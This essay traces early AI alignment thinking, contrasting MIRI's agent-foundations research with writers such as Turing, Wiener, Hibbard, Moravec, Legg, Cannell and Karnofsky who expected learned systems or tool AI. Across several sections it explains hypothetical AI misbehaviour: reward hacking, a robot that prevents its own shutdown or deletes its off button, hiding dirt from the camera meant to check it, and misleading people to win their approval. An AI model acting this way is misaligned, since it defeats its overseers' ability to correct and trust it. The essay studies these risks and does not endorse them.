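# Writers before 2018 who expected advanced AI to be learned by ordinary machine-learning methods

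## What most alignment writing assumed before 2018

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to try to do what its developers or users intend. People were writing about it at length by 2004, well before any system was capable enough to test their ideas on. The main center of this early work was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), called the Singularity Institute until 2013. Its researchers mostly studied idealised agents rather than the machine-learning programs of their day. These agents were imagined decision-makers with an explicit goal and often unlimited computing power, and researchers hoped to prove things about them mathematically. MIRI later named this kind of research agent foundations.

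A smaller number of writers departed from the dominant view. They assumed that powerful AI would come from training methods already in use, or that it would arrive as tools and services with no single agent in charge. Calling the other view dominant is a judgement based on which work people knew and discussed, not on a count of papers.

### Programs, learning and goals

A hand-written program follows rules that a programmer spelled out. For such a program to recognise cats in photographs, the programmer would have to describe what a cat looks like in every pose and light. Soares and Fallenstein call this "implausibly difficult" in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (2014), MIRI's first technical agenda, but add that people can build a system that learns to identify cats. The programmer of a learned system writes a learning procedure and supplies examples,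 and the system acquires its behaviour through training.

Many learned systems are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic operations containing a great many adjustable numbers called weights. During training, a program feeds in an example, measures how far the output is from the right answer, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that shrinks the error. This method is called gradient descent. After enough repetitions, the network gives good answers. No person chooses the final weights or can tell what the network has learned by glancing at them.

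Reinforcement learning trains a system with a score, called the reward, instead of right answers. The system tries actions, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The reward may come from a program, such as one that counts points in a video game, or from a person who presses a button when the system does something useful.

A utility function is a different thing, though it is easy to confuse with a reward. It assigns a number to every possible outcome. An agent with utility function $U$ considers each action $a$ in the set $A$ of actions open to it, works out the average utility of what might follow, and takes the best:

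$$a^* = \arg\max_{a \in A} \mathbb{E}[U \mid a]$$

An agent uses its utility function to make decisions, whereas training uses the reward to adjust the network's weights. A network that scored well in training may end up pursuing the reward, something that merely correlated with it, or nothing one would naturally call a goal. Much of the disagreement between the two camps is about how much this possible mismatch between the reward and what the network pursues matters.

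### An agent that rewrites itself

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, an early text from the institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky treated safety as the design of "benevolent goal architectures". He assumed that designers would build the goal system and asked what it should look like.

The goal system had to survive the AI's repeated rewriting of its own code. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine cleverer than any person could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and that this process would soon leave human intelligence far behind. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, begins from this "intelligence explosion". If it happens, the code the programmers wrote matters less than whatever persists through all the rewriting.

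In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) wrote that a "Friendly" AI required, among other things, preserving a fixed target in a self-modifying goal system and choosing something good to do with the AI. He thought the hard part was finding a framework for the target that did not wipe out humanity by default. He also listed easier projects that would wipe out humanity, including using trial and error to find a few designs that work, without necessarily understanding why, and tacking them together. He warned that an AI trained to make humans smile might acquire a utility function that tiling the solar system with tiny smiley faces would satisfy.

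In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, Yudkowsky (2013) argued that the designers needed near-certainty that each rewrite would preserve the AI's goal, because small risks add up over many rewrites. If each rewrite has an independent probability $p$ of corrupting the goal, the goal survives $n$ rewrites with probability $(1-p)^n$. With $p$ at 1%, an invented figure, that is about 37% after a hundred rewrites and about 0.004% after a thousand. Checking average performance on a set of test problems will not make $p$ small enough. A mathematical proof is as strong as its axioms and adds no new risk at each step, so Yudkowsky thought that something like proof might suit certain kinds of self-modification.

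Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff therefore modelled "tiling" agents, which approve the construction of successors very like themselves, goals included, so that the pattern repeats. The simplest version had a problem that stems from Gödel's incompleteness theorems. An agent that relies on formal proof cannot in general prove that its own proof system is trustworthy, so it has trouble approving a successor that reasons in the same way. They found partial solutions for agents that use logic, but the problem remained open for agents that reason with probabilities. Yudkowsky conceded that the paper was "very far off from how a realistic AI would work", but held that anyone who could not answer these simple questions must be very far from building a stable self-modifying AI.

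In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) asked whether agents that discover they can change their own source code would do so, for instance to swap a hard goal for an easy one.

### The case for theory first

Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, made the general argument in "MIRI's Approach" (MIRI 2015). He proposed finding research problems by asking what we would still be unable to solve if the challenge were far simpler. He claimed the answers would be useful whatever architecture the first smarter-than-human systems had.

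Soares granted that trial and error with deep neural networks had produced many useful applications, but he wanted much more confidence in a superintelligent system before anyone switched it on. He pointed to a 2002 experiment in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used a genetic algorithm, a program that varies and selects designs, to evolve an oscillating circuit. One of the resulting designs did without the capacitors that a human engineer would have used. It used the circuit tracks as a radio receiver and amplified a signal from a nearby computer. If the researchers had tested everything on a simulated board, they would have simulated only the features they thought relevant, which would not have included radio reception. Their tests would have missed the problem, and Soares expected a smarter search to find stranger solutions.

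The essay then presents the thought experiment it is best known for. You have a computer the size of Jupiter, connected to robotic factories, and your very simple goal is to make as much diamond as possible. What program would you write?

Some problems do yield to unlimited computing power. Suppose an indestructible box poses questions and scores the answers. A program can treat every possible program, up to some length, as a hypothesis about how the box works. It discards those that do not fit what it has observed, favours the simpler ones among the rest, and gives whatever answers they predict will score highest. It never needs to know what is inside a hypothesis, because all it needs is the predicted score. (If the box is destructible, the best plan is probably to break it open and fix the score.)

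The program receives no score for making diamond, so it has to find and count the carbon atoms in its model of the world that are bonded to four others. It must still be able to do this after it learns that atoms consist of protons, neutrons and electrons, which changes the model its goal was defined in. Nobody knew how to write such a program, even for the Jupiter-sized computer. A supervisor could press a reward button whenever the machine did something useful for making diamonds, but Soares argued that correct behaviour in highly intelligent systems will not always reduce to maximising a signal that a much less intelligent supervisor controls.

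Soares used chess to argue that it helps to solve a problem in principle, even if the solution would need a computer far larger than any real one. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe maintained that no machine could play chess, because no move necessarily follows from the one before. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a machine could play perfectly by searching the tree of possible games and working backwards. No computer could search the whole tree, and Deep Blue did not try to when it beat the world champion. But a programmer who lacked the ideas of a game tree and backtracking would not have been ready to write a practical chess program. Soares added that Alan Turing and Alonzo Church had developed a theory of computation before there were computers to apply it to, and that Andrey Kolmogorov had given probability firm foundations after centuries of paradox. Theorists have a decent record of preparing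 the ground early, which Soares observed is not true of people who forecast technology.

The case is stronger than its critics sometimes allow, for two further reasons. First, some mistakes may permit no second attempt. In MIRI's *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*, the transcript of a talk at Google, Soares compared advanced AI to a space probe, which engineers can send new software only if its antenna, its receiver and the code that installs the update already work. Second, the argument does not depend on theorists building the first powerful AI, so the success of neural networks does not refute it. Soares and Fallenstein allowed that systems made of poorly understood heuristics might reach superintelligence, but they thought it unlikely that anyone could then align such systems.

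*MIRI's Approach* is vulnerable where it moves from "we could not do this with unlimited computing power" to "we lack a concept that we will need". Soares also posted the essay on LessWrong, where Jacob Cannell, who favoured neural networks, attacked this step in the comments. He suggested that assuming unlimited computing power might make a problem harder to think about, because it encourages one to model the far future in more detail than any real system could. He preferred to start with something limited and test it early, for example with a population of a hundred childlike AIs, and propagate the safest designs. Kaj Sotala commented that the diamond puzzle might be partly an artefact of the idealisation. A machine with infinite resources can derive everything from one true model of the world, but a real machine has to switch between rough models as the task requires, and its goals help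 to determine which details the finer models contain.

Soares answered with the example of 1970s expert systems, programs that used ad hoc rules to reason from databases of facts. Their builders could have declared that the world is messy and that only messy solutions exist. Then Judea Pearl and others formalised reasoning about probability and cause, which made a whole class of ad hoc methods obsolete. Soares expected more advances like this, and thought a programmer from the future would be able to walk him through the algorithm by which an AI builds its picture of the world. He asked whether Cannell believed the programmer would instead say "it's just a big neural net that I trained for a long time". Cannell replied that Pearl's methods had displaced expert systems in only a few fields, while neural networks were displacing them almost everywhere. The networks were more complex than what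 they replaced, but training generated the complexity automatically. The big neural net was the better guess about how people would build capable systems. It does not resolve Soares's worry, since a programmer who can say no more than that can tell people little about whether the system is safe.

### One robot, two questions

An agent-foundations researcher asks which utility function an office-cleaning robot should have. A first try is a function that equals 1 if the floor is clean and 0 if it is not.

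In the Google talk, Soares worked through almost the same case, using the enchanted broom that fills a cauldron for Mickey Mouse in *Fantasia*. The first problem is that the broom's utility function leaves out much of what Mickey's own would contain, including a penalty for flooding the workshop and an enormous one for killing somebody. The second is that the agent maximises expected utility. A robot that is 99.9% sure the floor is clean can still raise that probability by scrubbing again, and will use any spare resources to do so. An off switch is not a simple remedy either, because a robot that is switched off cleans no floors, so a plan that prevents the switching-off scores higher.

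One attempted repair adds a compensating term:

$$U = \begin{cases} U_{\text{clean}} & \text{if nobody has pressed the button} \\ U_{\text{off}} + \theta & \text{if somebody has} \end{cases}$$

$$\theta = \max_a \mathbb{E}[U_{\text{clean}} \mid a] - \max_a \mathbb{E}[U_{\text{off}} \mid a]$$

Here $U_{\text{off}}$ is 1 if the robot has shut down and 0 otherwise, and $\theta$ makes the robot's highest expected utility the same whether or not the button is pressed. The robot therefore gains nothing by guarding the button or pressing it, but it also gains nothing by keeping the button working. Soares showed that such an agent acts as if the button will never be pressed, and would approve a software update that deletes the button as unused code. MIRI had found no method that met all its requirements.

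This account leaves out how the robot came to have $U$. A machine-learning engineer would put a neural network in the robot, give it a reward for every patch of floor that its camera registers as clean, and ask what training on this reward will produce. It may produce a robot that cleans, or one that sweeps the dirt under the carpet, out of the camera's view. Or the robot may do well in the offices where it trained, then mop over a laptop left on the floor of a new one. The engineer cannot tell which will happen from the reward formula alone, and has to train the robot, watch it, try it in unfamiliar buildings, and if possible look inside the network.

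MIRI did consider the engineer's question. Soares and Fallenstein wanted agents to learn values from data and did not expect anyone to write out human intentions by hand. They worried that an agent shown many examples of happy people might build animatronic figures that mimic happiness. In the Google talk, Soares pointed out that natural selection optimised human brains for genetic fitness alone, yet humans use birth control. He expected gradient descent on a black box to likewise produce a system whose goal matched the intended one in training but differed from it elsewhere. He took this as a reason to want theory that would let people look inside the system and check which goal it had.

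The two outlooks differ most in which problems they start with. In terms both sides could accept, MIRI's *New paper* (2016) described agent foundations as starting with the long-term problems that people understand least, and the rival approach as starting with those that apply most readily to present systems. In the same announcement, MIRI committed about half of its research time to a new agenda, meant for the case in which advanced AI came fairly soon and developed fairly directly from the machine learning of the day.

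### How made, how used, how it fails

We can identify each writer's assumptions by asking how they thought the system would be made, how people would use it, and how it would fail.

In the rough picture behind agent foundations, the AI system is new software. MIRI expected any highly reliable version to need at least some parts built from the ground up for safety and transparency, but left the rest of the design open. People give the system an objective, which it pursues in the world largely on its own. (In 2012 and 2013, MIRI took part in a debate over whether the system needed to act at all or could just answer questions and display options.) The system fails by pursuing the wrong objective too well, gathering resources and resisting correction along the way.

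The exceptions are the writers whose arguments about safety started from learned systems, tools or services, whether or not they also forecast a date. This includes someone who thought human-level AI was a century away but described a danger that training produces, and excludes someone who expected neural networks to get there within ten years but reasoned about safety from a perfect utility maximiser. Even some of MIRI's work is an exception, since its 2016 agenda is about how to align "learning systems".

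## Forerunners who wrote about machines that learn, 1950 to 2015

The idea of teaching a machine, instead of writing out everything it should do, is about as old as the electronic computer. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Alan Turing (1950) proposed the imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in typed conversation. He guessed that a machine would need about $10^9$ binary digits of storage to play it well. He wrote roughly a thousand digits of program a day, and at that pace sixty programmers would need fifty years to write that much, if they discarded nothing. Turing wanted a faster method, so he proposed teaching the machine.

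Turing suggested programming the mind of a child and then educating it. He supposed that a child's brain is like a new notebook, with little mechanism and lots of blank sheets, so it might be easy to program. The experimenter would build one child machine, see how well it learned, alter the design and try again. Natural selection works in the same way, but Turing expected the experimenter to be quicker, because a person who can trace a weakness to its cause can often think of a fix.

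Turing proposed to teach the machine partly through rewards and punishments, much as in reinforcement learning today. He had built a small machine of this kind and taught it a few things, but his methods were too unorthodox for him to call the experiment a success. He noted that a pupil taught only this way can receive no more information than the number of rewards and punishments, so a child would have to be punished many times to learn a long poem. He therefore wanted the teacher to be able to give orders in some language as well. He also considered building in a system of logic, so that the machine would start its homework when given the statements "Teacher says 'Do your homework now'" and "Everything that teacher says is true".

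Turing wrote that the teacher of a learning machine will often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though still able to some extent to predict what the pupil will do. Someone who uses a computer for calculation aims instead to have a clear picture of its state at every moment. Turing did not think that watching the machine from outside would make up for the teacher's ignorance. He had written a program for the Manchester computer that used only 1,000 units of storage and answered any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict the next one.

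Turing described learning as a search for behaviour that would satisfy the teacher. He thought a very large number of behaviours probably would, and he saw this as an advantage because a partly random search should then find one. He did not discuss how differently those behaviours might turn out in situations the teacher had never set. That question later became the main point of contention between Bill Hibbard and Eliezer Yudkowsky.

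### A checkers player that beat its programmer

By the end of the 1950s, Arthur Samuel of IBM had written a program that improved at checkers with practice. Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, discussed the program in a lecture in December 1959 and then in *Science*, in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). He rejected the belief that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put into it. He argued that machines can and do overcome some of their designers' limitations, and that this may make them both effective and dangerous.

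A simple game-playing machine gives each possible move a score. In the plainest version, the score of the position $s$ that a move leads to is a weighted sum:

$$V(s) = w_1 f_1(s) + w_2 f_2(s) + \dots + w_n f_n(s)$$

Each $f_i$ measures a factor the programmer picked, such as pieces gained or how freely the pieces can move, and each $w_i$ is the weight the machine gives it. If the weights are fixed, an opponent soon learns the machine's habits. A learning machine stops playing from time to time, reviews the record of past games, and works out which weights would have corresponded best to winning. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of this, such a machine could clearly outplay its programmer. It remained clumsy in the endgame because it used the same strategy throughout, and an almost empty board requires manoeuvre more than attack.

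Wiener concluded that people may eventually be able to understand any machine they build, but the machine may have finished acting long before they do. An off switch doesn't solve this, because an operator who doesn't know what the machine is doing won't know when to use it. Wiener compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who falls over because he can't sense where his limbs are.

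The checkers program is weak evidence for all of this. Samuel chose the factors, and anyone could read the weights, so the program was far less opaque than the pupil Turing had in mind. Samuel published a refutation of Wiener in *Science* the same year, arguing that a machine has no will and that, malfunctions aside, nothing comes out that has not been put in. Years later, in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, he still wrote of Wiener's "later obsession with the dangers of automation". Samuel was right that every weight came from a procedure he had written. But a person can write such a procedure without knowing which weights it will settle on or what moves will follow, which is all Wiener's argument required.

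His best example was a machine that learns when to press the button in a nuclear war. It would have to learn from a war game, because fighting enough real wars to train it would probably wipe out humanity. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may find a policy that wins on points but sacrifices everything else, including national survival. Researchers now call this reward hacking, which means scoring well on the reward as written while failing at the intended task. The example also involves distributional shift, a difference between the situations a system trains on and those it meets in use, because the machine would be trained on a game and used in a real war.

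Wiener added the example of a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner goes bankrupt because it makes far more bottles than he can sell. He also told the story of the sorcerer's apprentice and the broom, which Soares reused for MIRI more than half a century later. He wrote that people who cannot interfere with a machine once it has started had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

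That sentence fits the case of a designer who writes down a goal better than it fits the war game, where people supply a scoring rule and training uses it to produce a policy. Wiener didn't ask whether the trained machine would have that rule as its purpose.

### Human happiness as the reward

Wiener warned against training machines on the wrong thing but did not propose a right one. Bill Hibbard, who worked on data visualisation at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, proposed one in *Super-intelligent Machines* (Hibbard 2001), a column for a computer-graphics periodical. He began by rejecting Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which forbid robots to harm people. Laws are ambiguous and somebody has to interpret them, and he disliked the idea of "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes". He compared controlling a machine with laws to building intelligence from the rules in an expert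 system, which had not worked. Researchers were turning to neural networks and other learning machines. Anything that learns by reinforcement needs values that encourage some behaviours and discourage others, and Hibbard wanted people to choose those values so that the machine would, in effect, love everyone.

In the first stage of the method, people build fairly simple machines that learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in faces, voices and body language. In the second, they hard-wire what those machines have learned into a much more capable machine as its innate values, so that human happiness reinforces whatever the machine has been doing and unhappiness discourages it. The machine would also learn to predict future happiness, and things like health and wealth, and would treat those predictions as values too.

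Let $h(x)$ stand for how happy people really are in a situation $x$, and $\hat{h}(x)$ for the recogniser's reading. Training brings the two close together on a set $D$ of examples:

$$\hat{h}(x) \approx h(x) \quad \text{for } x \in D$$

The capable machine then learns to bring about situations where $\hat{h}$ is high. Some of these will lie outside $D$, and may be ones nobody has ever seen.

Hibbard warned against reducing the machine's values to a single number, such as average happiness, because this might reinforce behaviour that caused the deaths of unhappy people. He preferred the example of a mother, who values each of her children and gives most attention where it is most needed. He thought the machine should have no values in its own interest. He imagined one or a few enormous minds talking with billions of people at once, and he hoped that voters would insist on regulation, as they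 do for cars and household chemicals. He expected intelligent machines within about 100 years, whereas Ray Kurzweil expected them in about 30.

### The dispute over smiling faces

Yudkowsky had already warned in 2004 about an AI trained to make people smile. In 2006 he circulated a draft chapter on AI risk in which he quoted Hibbard's plan and asked whether a machine built that way would tile the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces. The two argued about it that June on SL4, a mailing list for people interested in superhuman intelligence.

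Yudkowsky's case began with a story about tanks, which he told most fully in a later essay. In the story, researchers had 100 photographs of camouflaged tanks and 100 of empty forest. They trained a neural network on half of the photographs, and it classified the other half perfectly. When the Pentagon ran its own tests, the network did no better than chance. The tanks had been photographed on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, and the network had learned to recognize the weather. In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky admitted that he had never found a source for the story and that it might not be true.

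He also had an argument that does not need the story. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are $2^{65{,}536}$ possible images. A concept such as "smile" sorts every image into yes or no, which makes

$$2^{\,2^{65{,}536}}$$

possible concepts. Any realistic set of labelled photographs leaves a vast number of them standing. Suppose the training data contains three smiles labelled yes, and some frowns, cats and boats labelled no. A concept that counts a molecular smiley face as a smile fits this data perfectly, and so does one that doesn't. What the machine does with its first molecular smiley face depends on how it generalises, and the photographs do not settle that.

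Hibbard (2006) objected by email that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a recogniser more accurate than any human, and that tiny pictures would certainly not fool it. He then asked which kind of failure Yudkowsky was alleging, since the tank network had failed at intelligence, whereas the smiley-face machine was supposed to excel at everything except telling a person from a picture. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) called the assumptions contradictory because they made the AI intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too unintelligent to see that a smiley face is not a human face.

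Yudkowsky answered that people do not hand the AI its code and ask whether the code does what they meant, because the AI is the code. In a second email he agreed that a superintelligence could tell a molecular smiley face from a smiling human, and that an ordinary neural network could too. A machine can notice that two things differ just by comparing them, but to classify them correctly as good or bad, it needs to know how its makers wanted to make that distinction.

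Hibbard was right about what the machine would know, and Yudkowsky had little quarrel with him on that point. A machine that can rebuild a galaxy could presumably also work out that people would be appalled by the result. But the reward in the 2001 design comes from $\hat{h}$, which simpler machines learned earlier and the designers then froze. Smiley faces will therefore keep earning reward even if the capable machine knows that $\hat{h}$ is wrong about them. This resolves Hibbard's contradiction, because the brilliance and the stupidity belong to different parts of the system.

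Hibbard's better answer was to change the design. In 2004, his *Reinforcement Learning as a Context for Integrating AI Research* had proposed two processes that keep learning side by side. The first learns to recognise people and their happiness, and is rewarded when people agree with it. The second learns how to act, and is rewarded for happiness as the first currently recognises it. By 2006 he had repudiated the frozen recogniser, which no longer learns. He now argued that a sufficiently intelligent mind rewarded for agreeing with people will learn to classify things as they generally do, and hardly anyone thinks a molecular smiley face is a human being.

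This does address what the machine is trained to pursue. Yudkowsky saw no relevant difference, but his reasons vary in quality. He pointed out that a young AI cannot make molecular smiley faces, so nobody will correct it about them, and that by the time it can, a few frantic human frowns will be outweighed by trillions of tiny smiles. That holds if the machine goes from harmless to overwhelming in roughly one step. If it improves gradually, people will see cruder fakes first and can label them as fakes. The same reply applies to his suggestion that the AI would manufacture tiny speakers that chirp "Yes! Good job!" A more difficult possibility for Hibbard is that the machine could get sincere agreement from real people by misleading them, even while classifying every object in the universe just as people do.

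In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky makes his strongest argument by assuming that the machine has a perfect concept of a human smile. While the machine is weak, it can only produce smiles by pleasing people, and everything looks fine. Once it is strong enough, it can wire people's faces into a permanent grin. It still classifies these faces correctly, since they are human and smiling. But Hibbard wanted smiles only as a sign of happiness, and a powerful machine can produce them without making people happy.

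This criticism is a little unfair to Hibbard, because he had asked for more than smiles. He had sent Yudkowsky a stronger scenario to attack, in which the machine models what gives each person long-term happiness, gives extra weight to unhappiness, and counts the dead as maximally unhappy so that it gains nothing by killing miserable people. Yudkowsky said this was rearranging deck chairs on the *Titanic*, but he did not show how it would fail. The general worry still holds, because a machine can only learn from things it can measure.

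His other evidence establishes less than he wanted. Nothing in the tank network's training data showed that the weather was irrelevant, and adding photographs of tanks in sunshine would have corrected this. The count of possible concepts shows that examples alone cannot determine how a machine generalises, but it does not show how likely a given learning method is to generalise badly. Yudkowsky himself said the result depends on how the AI performs induction. Both men also assumed that a machine trained on a reward will end up pursuing that reward, which training does not guarantee.

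Yudkowsky and Hibbard disagreed more fundamentally about how much assurance to seek. Yudkowsky wanted something close to proof that an AI would keep its goal. Hibbard did not think anyone could prove that an AI would stay friendly forever, so he considered a design that was "more likely" to be friendly about the best anyone could achieve. Neither persuaded the other, and the example of the smiling faces reappeared in 2013 in another argument about whether an intelligent machine would do what its makers meant.

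### Learning plus computing power

Hibbard did not specify which learning algorithm would produce intelligence, and said that nobody knew of one in 2006. A few other writers thought the algorithm would be fairly simple and that what was missing was computing power. This view was later called the scaling hypothesis. *The Scaling Hypothesis*, by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern, describes it as the view that intelligence is just simple neural units and learning algorithms applied to varied experience at a large enough scale.

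Forecasts of this type had a poor record. In a study of old AI predictions for the Open Philanthropy Project, Muehlhauser (2016) quotes a plan that I. J. Good published in 1962. Good thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He expected a machine with the intelligence of a baby to cost many times more, and a baby Newton only slightly more than that. People could then educate the baby Newton, teach it how it was made, and ask it to design a better machine. Good guessed that this would happen in 1978 and cost between $50 million and $5 billion. By 1970 he had moved his guess to about 1994, give or take ten years. According to Muehlhauser, few experts after about 1973 discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility, partly because they remembered how such optimism had turned out.

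Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, put the forecast on a firmer footing by measuring the brain against something engineers could already do. He used the retina, because people understand fairly well what it computes. In *When Will Computer Hardware Match the Human Brain?* (1998) he reckoned that it detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching a retina takes

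$$10^6 \times 10 \times 100 = 10^9 \text{ instructions per second.}$$

The whole brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives $10^{14}$ instructions per second for a brain. A computer that can match one retina therefore needs about 17 doublings of speed to match a brain. At 18 months per doubling, that takes about 25 years, and Moravec expected cheap machines with this much power in the 2020s.

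Moravec had to assume that the rest of the brain does about as much computing per gram as the retina, and that the right software would appear once the hardware was available. In support of the second assumption, he pointed out that AI programs had tended to improve as researchers got faster machines. He also cited the octopus, a clever animal whose large nervous system evolved separately from ours, as a sign that intelligence evolves whenever there are enough neurons. These arguments don't explain how the software would be created or what goals it would have.

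Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010, was more specific about the software. In blog posts at the end of 2009, 2010 and 2011, he gave the same forecast for human-level AI, a log-normal distribution with its peak at 2025, its mean at 2028 and a long tail of later dates. This implies a median of about 2027 and a 90% chance of arrival between roughly 2020 and 2040. In the last post he also predicted an "impressive proto-AGI" within eight years. It would have basic vision, hearing, movement and language, and would solve a range of simple problems, including some new to it. It would learn essentially all of these abilities rather than have them programmed in.

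Half of Legg's confidence came from projections of computing power like Moravec's, and half from neuroscience, where he thought researchers were at last finding out how the brain works. He thought a lab could copy the brain's main components as learning modules, wait for hardware to become cheap enough, and join them together. In 2011 an interviewer asked him how likely human extinction was within a year or so of human-level AI. He said maybe 5%, maybe 50%, and that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate.

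Legg's eight-year prediction ran to the end of 2019. *The Scaling Exponent Hypothesis*, a later essay on the same subject, says that GPT-2, a neural network that OpenAI trained to predict text and released that year, arguably vindicated the spirit of the prediction. GPT-2 had learned its abilities from data, as Legg predicted, but it could not see, hear or move, so it fulfilled the prediction in spirit at most.

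Jacob Cannell, who had argued with Soares about the diamond puzzle, made the most direct case that learning is enough. In *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* (2015), he compared two views of the brain. The older view, which was popular in evolutionary psychology, is that evolution built the mind out of many specialised modules, so anyone who wants to build a mind has to design a great many of them. The other is that the genes supply a general learning algorithm, some initial biases about what to learn and a fairly simple reward system, and the brain learns nearly everything else. Cannell's evidence included experiments in which surgeons rerouted a newborn ferret's visual nerves to the part of the brain that normally handles sound. That part learned to see, which would be surprising if evolution had built it specifically for hearing.

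If Cannell was right, a large enough artificial neural network with a good general learning rule should develop much as a brain does. In 2022 he put this as a rough formula, on which the capability of a well-designed network is proportional to

$$P = C \times T,$$

where $C$ is the rate at which it computes and $T$ is how long it trains. From this he gave general AI about a 75% chance of arriving by 2032. The argument bears on safety too, because a mind that learns nearly everything also learns most of what it values, and its upbringing becomes something that people can vary and test. Hence the population of childlike AIs he had suggested to Soares, which is Turing's child machine again, with safety as the thing the experimenter selects for.

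The ferret experiments are good evidence that the cortex is flexible, but weaker evidence about values. The reward system that turns human babies into reasonably decent adults evolved over a very long time, and Cannell's hypothesis does not explain how an engineer could write one.

In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern wrote that estimates like Moravec's were holding up. They had put the computing power for insect-level prototypes in the 2010s and for the first sub-human systems in the 2020s. By 2023 he was more critical of the forecasters as a group, and thought everyone except Legg, including Gwern himself, had been wrong about the prospects and timing of deep learning. He thought Moravec had done fairly well but had played down the role of training, expected too much of robots, and tended to pick dates that were too early. Even Legg was right partly for the wrong reasons, since most of DeepMind's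 brain-inspired research had been abandoned or forgotten by 2023 and the networks that succeeded owed very little to neuroscience.

If Moravec was off by only some years, Legg was not the only forecaster to come close, and in a large group of forecasters somebody will usually get close to the right date by luck. The projection from computing power deserves more credit than any one forecaster, because Moravec and Legg both relied on it and both arrived at roughly the right period. The neuroscience that Legg added did not help. Whether human-level AI arrives on Legg's schedule is a separate question, and the answer depends a good deal on what counts as human-level.

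Gwern put Yudkowsky among those who got the timing wrong, but thought he had a decent excuse, because in 2008 even the most enthusiastic neural-network researchers had little to show beyond winning contests at reading handwritten digits. Yudkowsky had never denied that neural networks could work. His main complaint was that nobody could see what went on inside them well enough to trust them with great power, and Gwern thought this was still true in 2023.

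## Tool AI and question-answering systems, 2012 to 2013

Holden Karnofsky asked why people had to trust an AI with great power at all. He was co-executive director of GiveWell, a charity evaluator that people kept asking to assess the Singularity Institute (later renamed MIRI). *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012) explains why he did not recommend it to donors.

Karnofsky objected mainly to the institute's plan, though he also criticised how the staff ran the place. He imagined that the institute had designed a utility function it believed was Friendly, that a hundred of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked the argument, and that the institute then switched on a vastly superhuman agent to maximise the function. He put the chance of disaster at over 90%. The proof might contain a mistake, the formal definition of safety might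 be wrong, or the AI's model of the world might have a flaw that shows up only after the AI has changed its surroundings. He thought complex plans usually fail when nobody gets feedback along the way. Soares later compared advanced AI to a space probe to argue that the theory has to be right first time. Karnofsky had much the same worry but concluded instead that people shouldn't switch on such an agent.

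### The Google Maps example

Google Maps considers many routes, scores each on things like distance and traffic, and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it. Deceiving the driver would serve no purpose, because the program isn't trying to get anyone to a destination. Karnofsky thought nearly all software worked like this or could easily be made to. IBM's Watson answered questions aloud on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could have listed its top answers with their scores instead.

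He defined a tool and an agent by two steps, of which they share the first. Let $P(A \mid D)$ be how well action $A$ is predicted to do on some measure, given a fixed set of data $D$. Both programs calculate

$$A^* = \arg\max_{A} P(A \mid D).$$

The agent then carries out $A^*$, while the tool only shows the user what $A^*$ is, what it would probably lead to and which other actions scored well. If programmers can separate the calculation from the step that follows, they can always make the system display its results instead of acting on them.

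Karnofsky distinguished tool AI from an oracle, a system that only answers questions. In the discussions he had seen, an oracle was a confined agent with its own utility function and a strong incentive to escape. His tool had no utility function, so there was no agent to confine.

Karnofsky argued that if a tool like this is possible, it makes sense to wait for it. It could help people think about Friendliness so well that all the earlier theory would become moot, and they could use it to test a utility function before putting it into an agent. He had already made this argument to Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who supported MIRI. In their published calls and emails (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011), Karnofsky compared MIRI's work to designing Facebook before the internet was in use.

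In the emails, Karnofsky also described how he thought people would build the system, which he mostly left out of the 2012 essay. He expected them to work out how humans turn data into predictions and then run the same method on better hardware. He doubted that a program could become generally intelligent by trial and error, because it would need a perfect simulation of the real world to practise in. So he differed from the usual view on how people would use AI, but he did not have a learned system in mind. This matters for his argument because it is easier to believe that a program can explain its reasoning clearly if people wrote that reasoning than if it came out of training.

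He was more afraid of the tool's owner than of the tool itself. He told Tallinn that the tool would be enormously dangerous because it would help its owner get whatever they wanted, including control of the world.

### Yudkowsky's reply

Karnofsky had described his tool to Tallinn as a few lines of code that go through every possible action, predict and score each outcome, and report the action with the best score. Yudkowsky replied in June 2012 that nobody knew how to write four parts of the tool: understanding what the user wants, predicting the consequences, searching a set of actions far too large to check, and explaining the result.

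He was especially doubtful about the search. People took about 15 years to prove that some position of a Rubik's Cube needs at least 20 moves to solve, and another 15 to find a computer method that solves any position in 20 or fewer. They did this by understanding the structure of the problem and inventing new programs. A tool that outdoes people at such problems also has to do original research and write programs, which is very different from scoring routes.

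He worried more about how the tool would explain its answers. An accurate explanation of why Deep Blue recommends a pawn move is a tree of billions of positions. If a tool proposes a DNA sequence for a protein that will cure cancer, people can't check that the protein will fold as predicted. After a dozen answers that they have to take on faith, the designers will ask for plans that people can understand, and the program will then be selecting wording for its effect on a reader.

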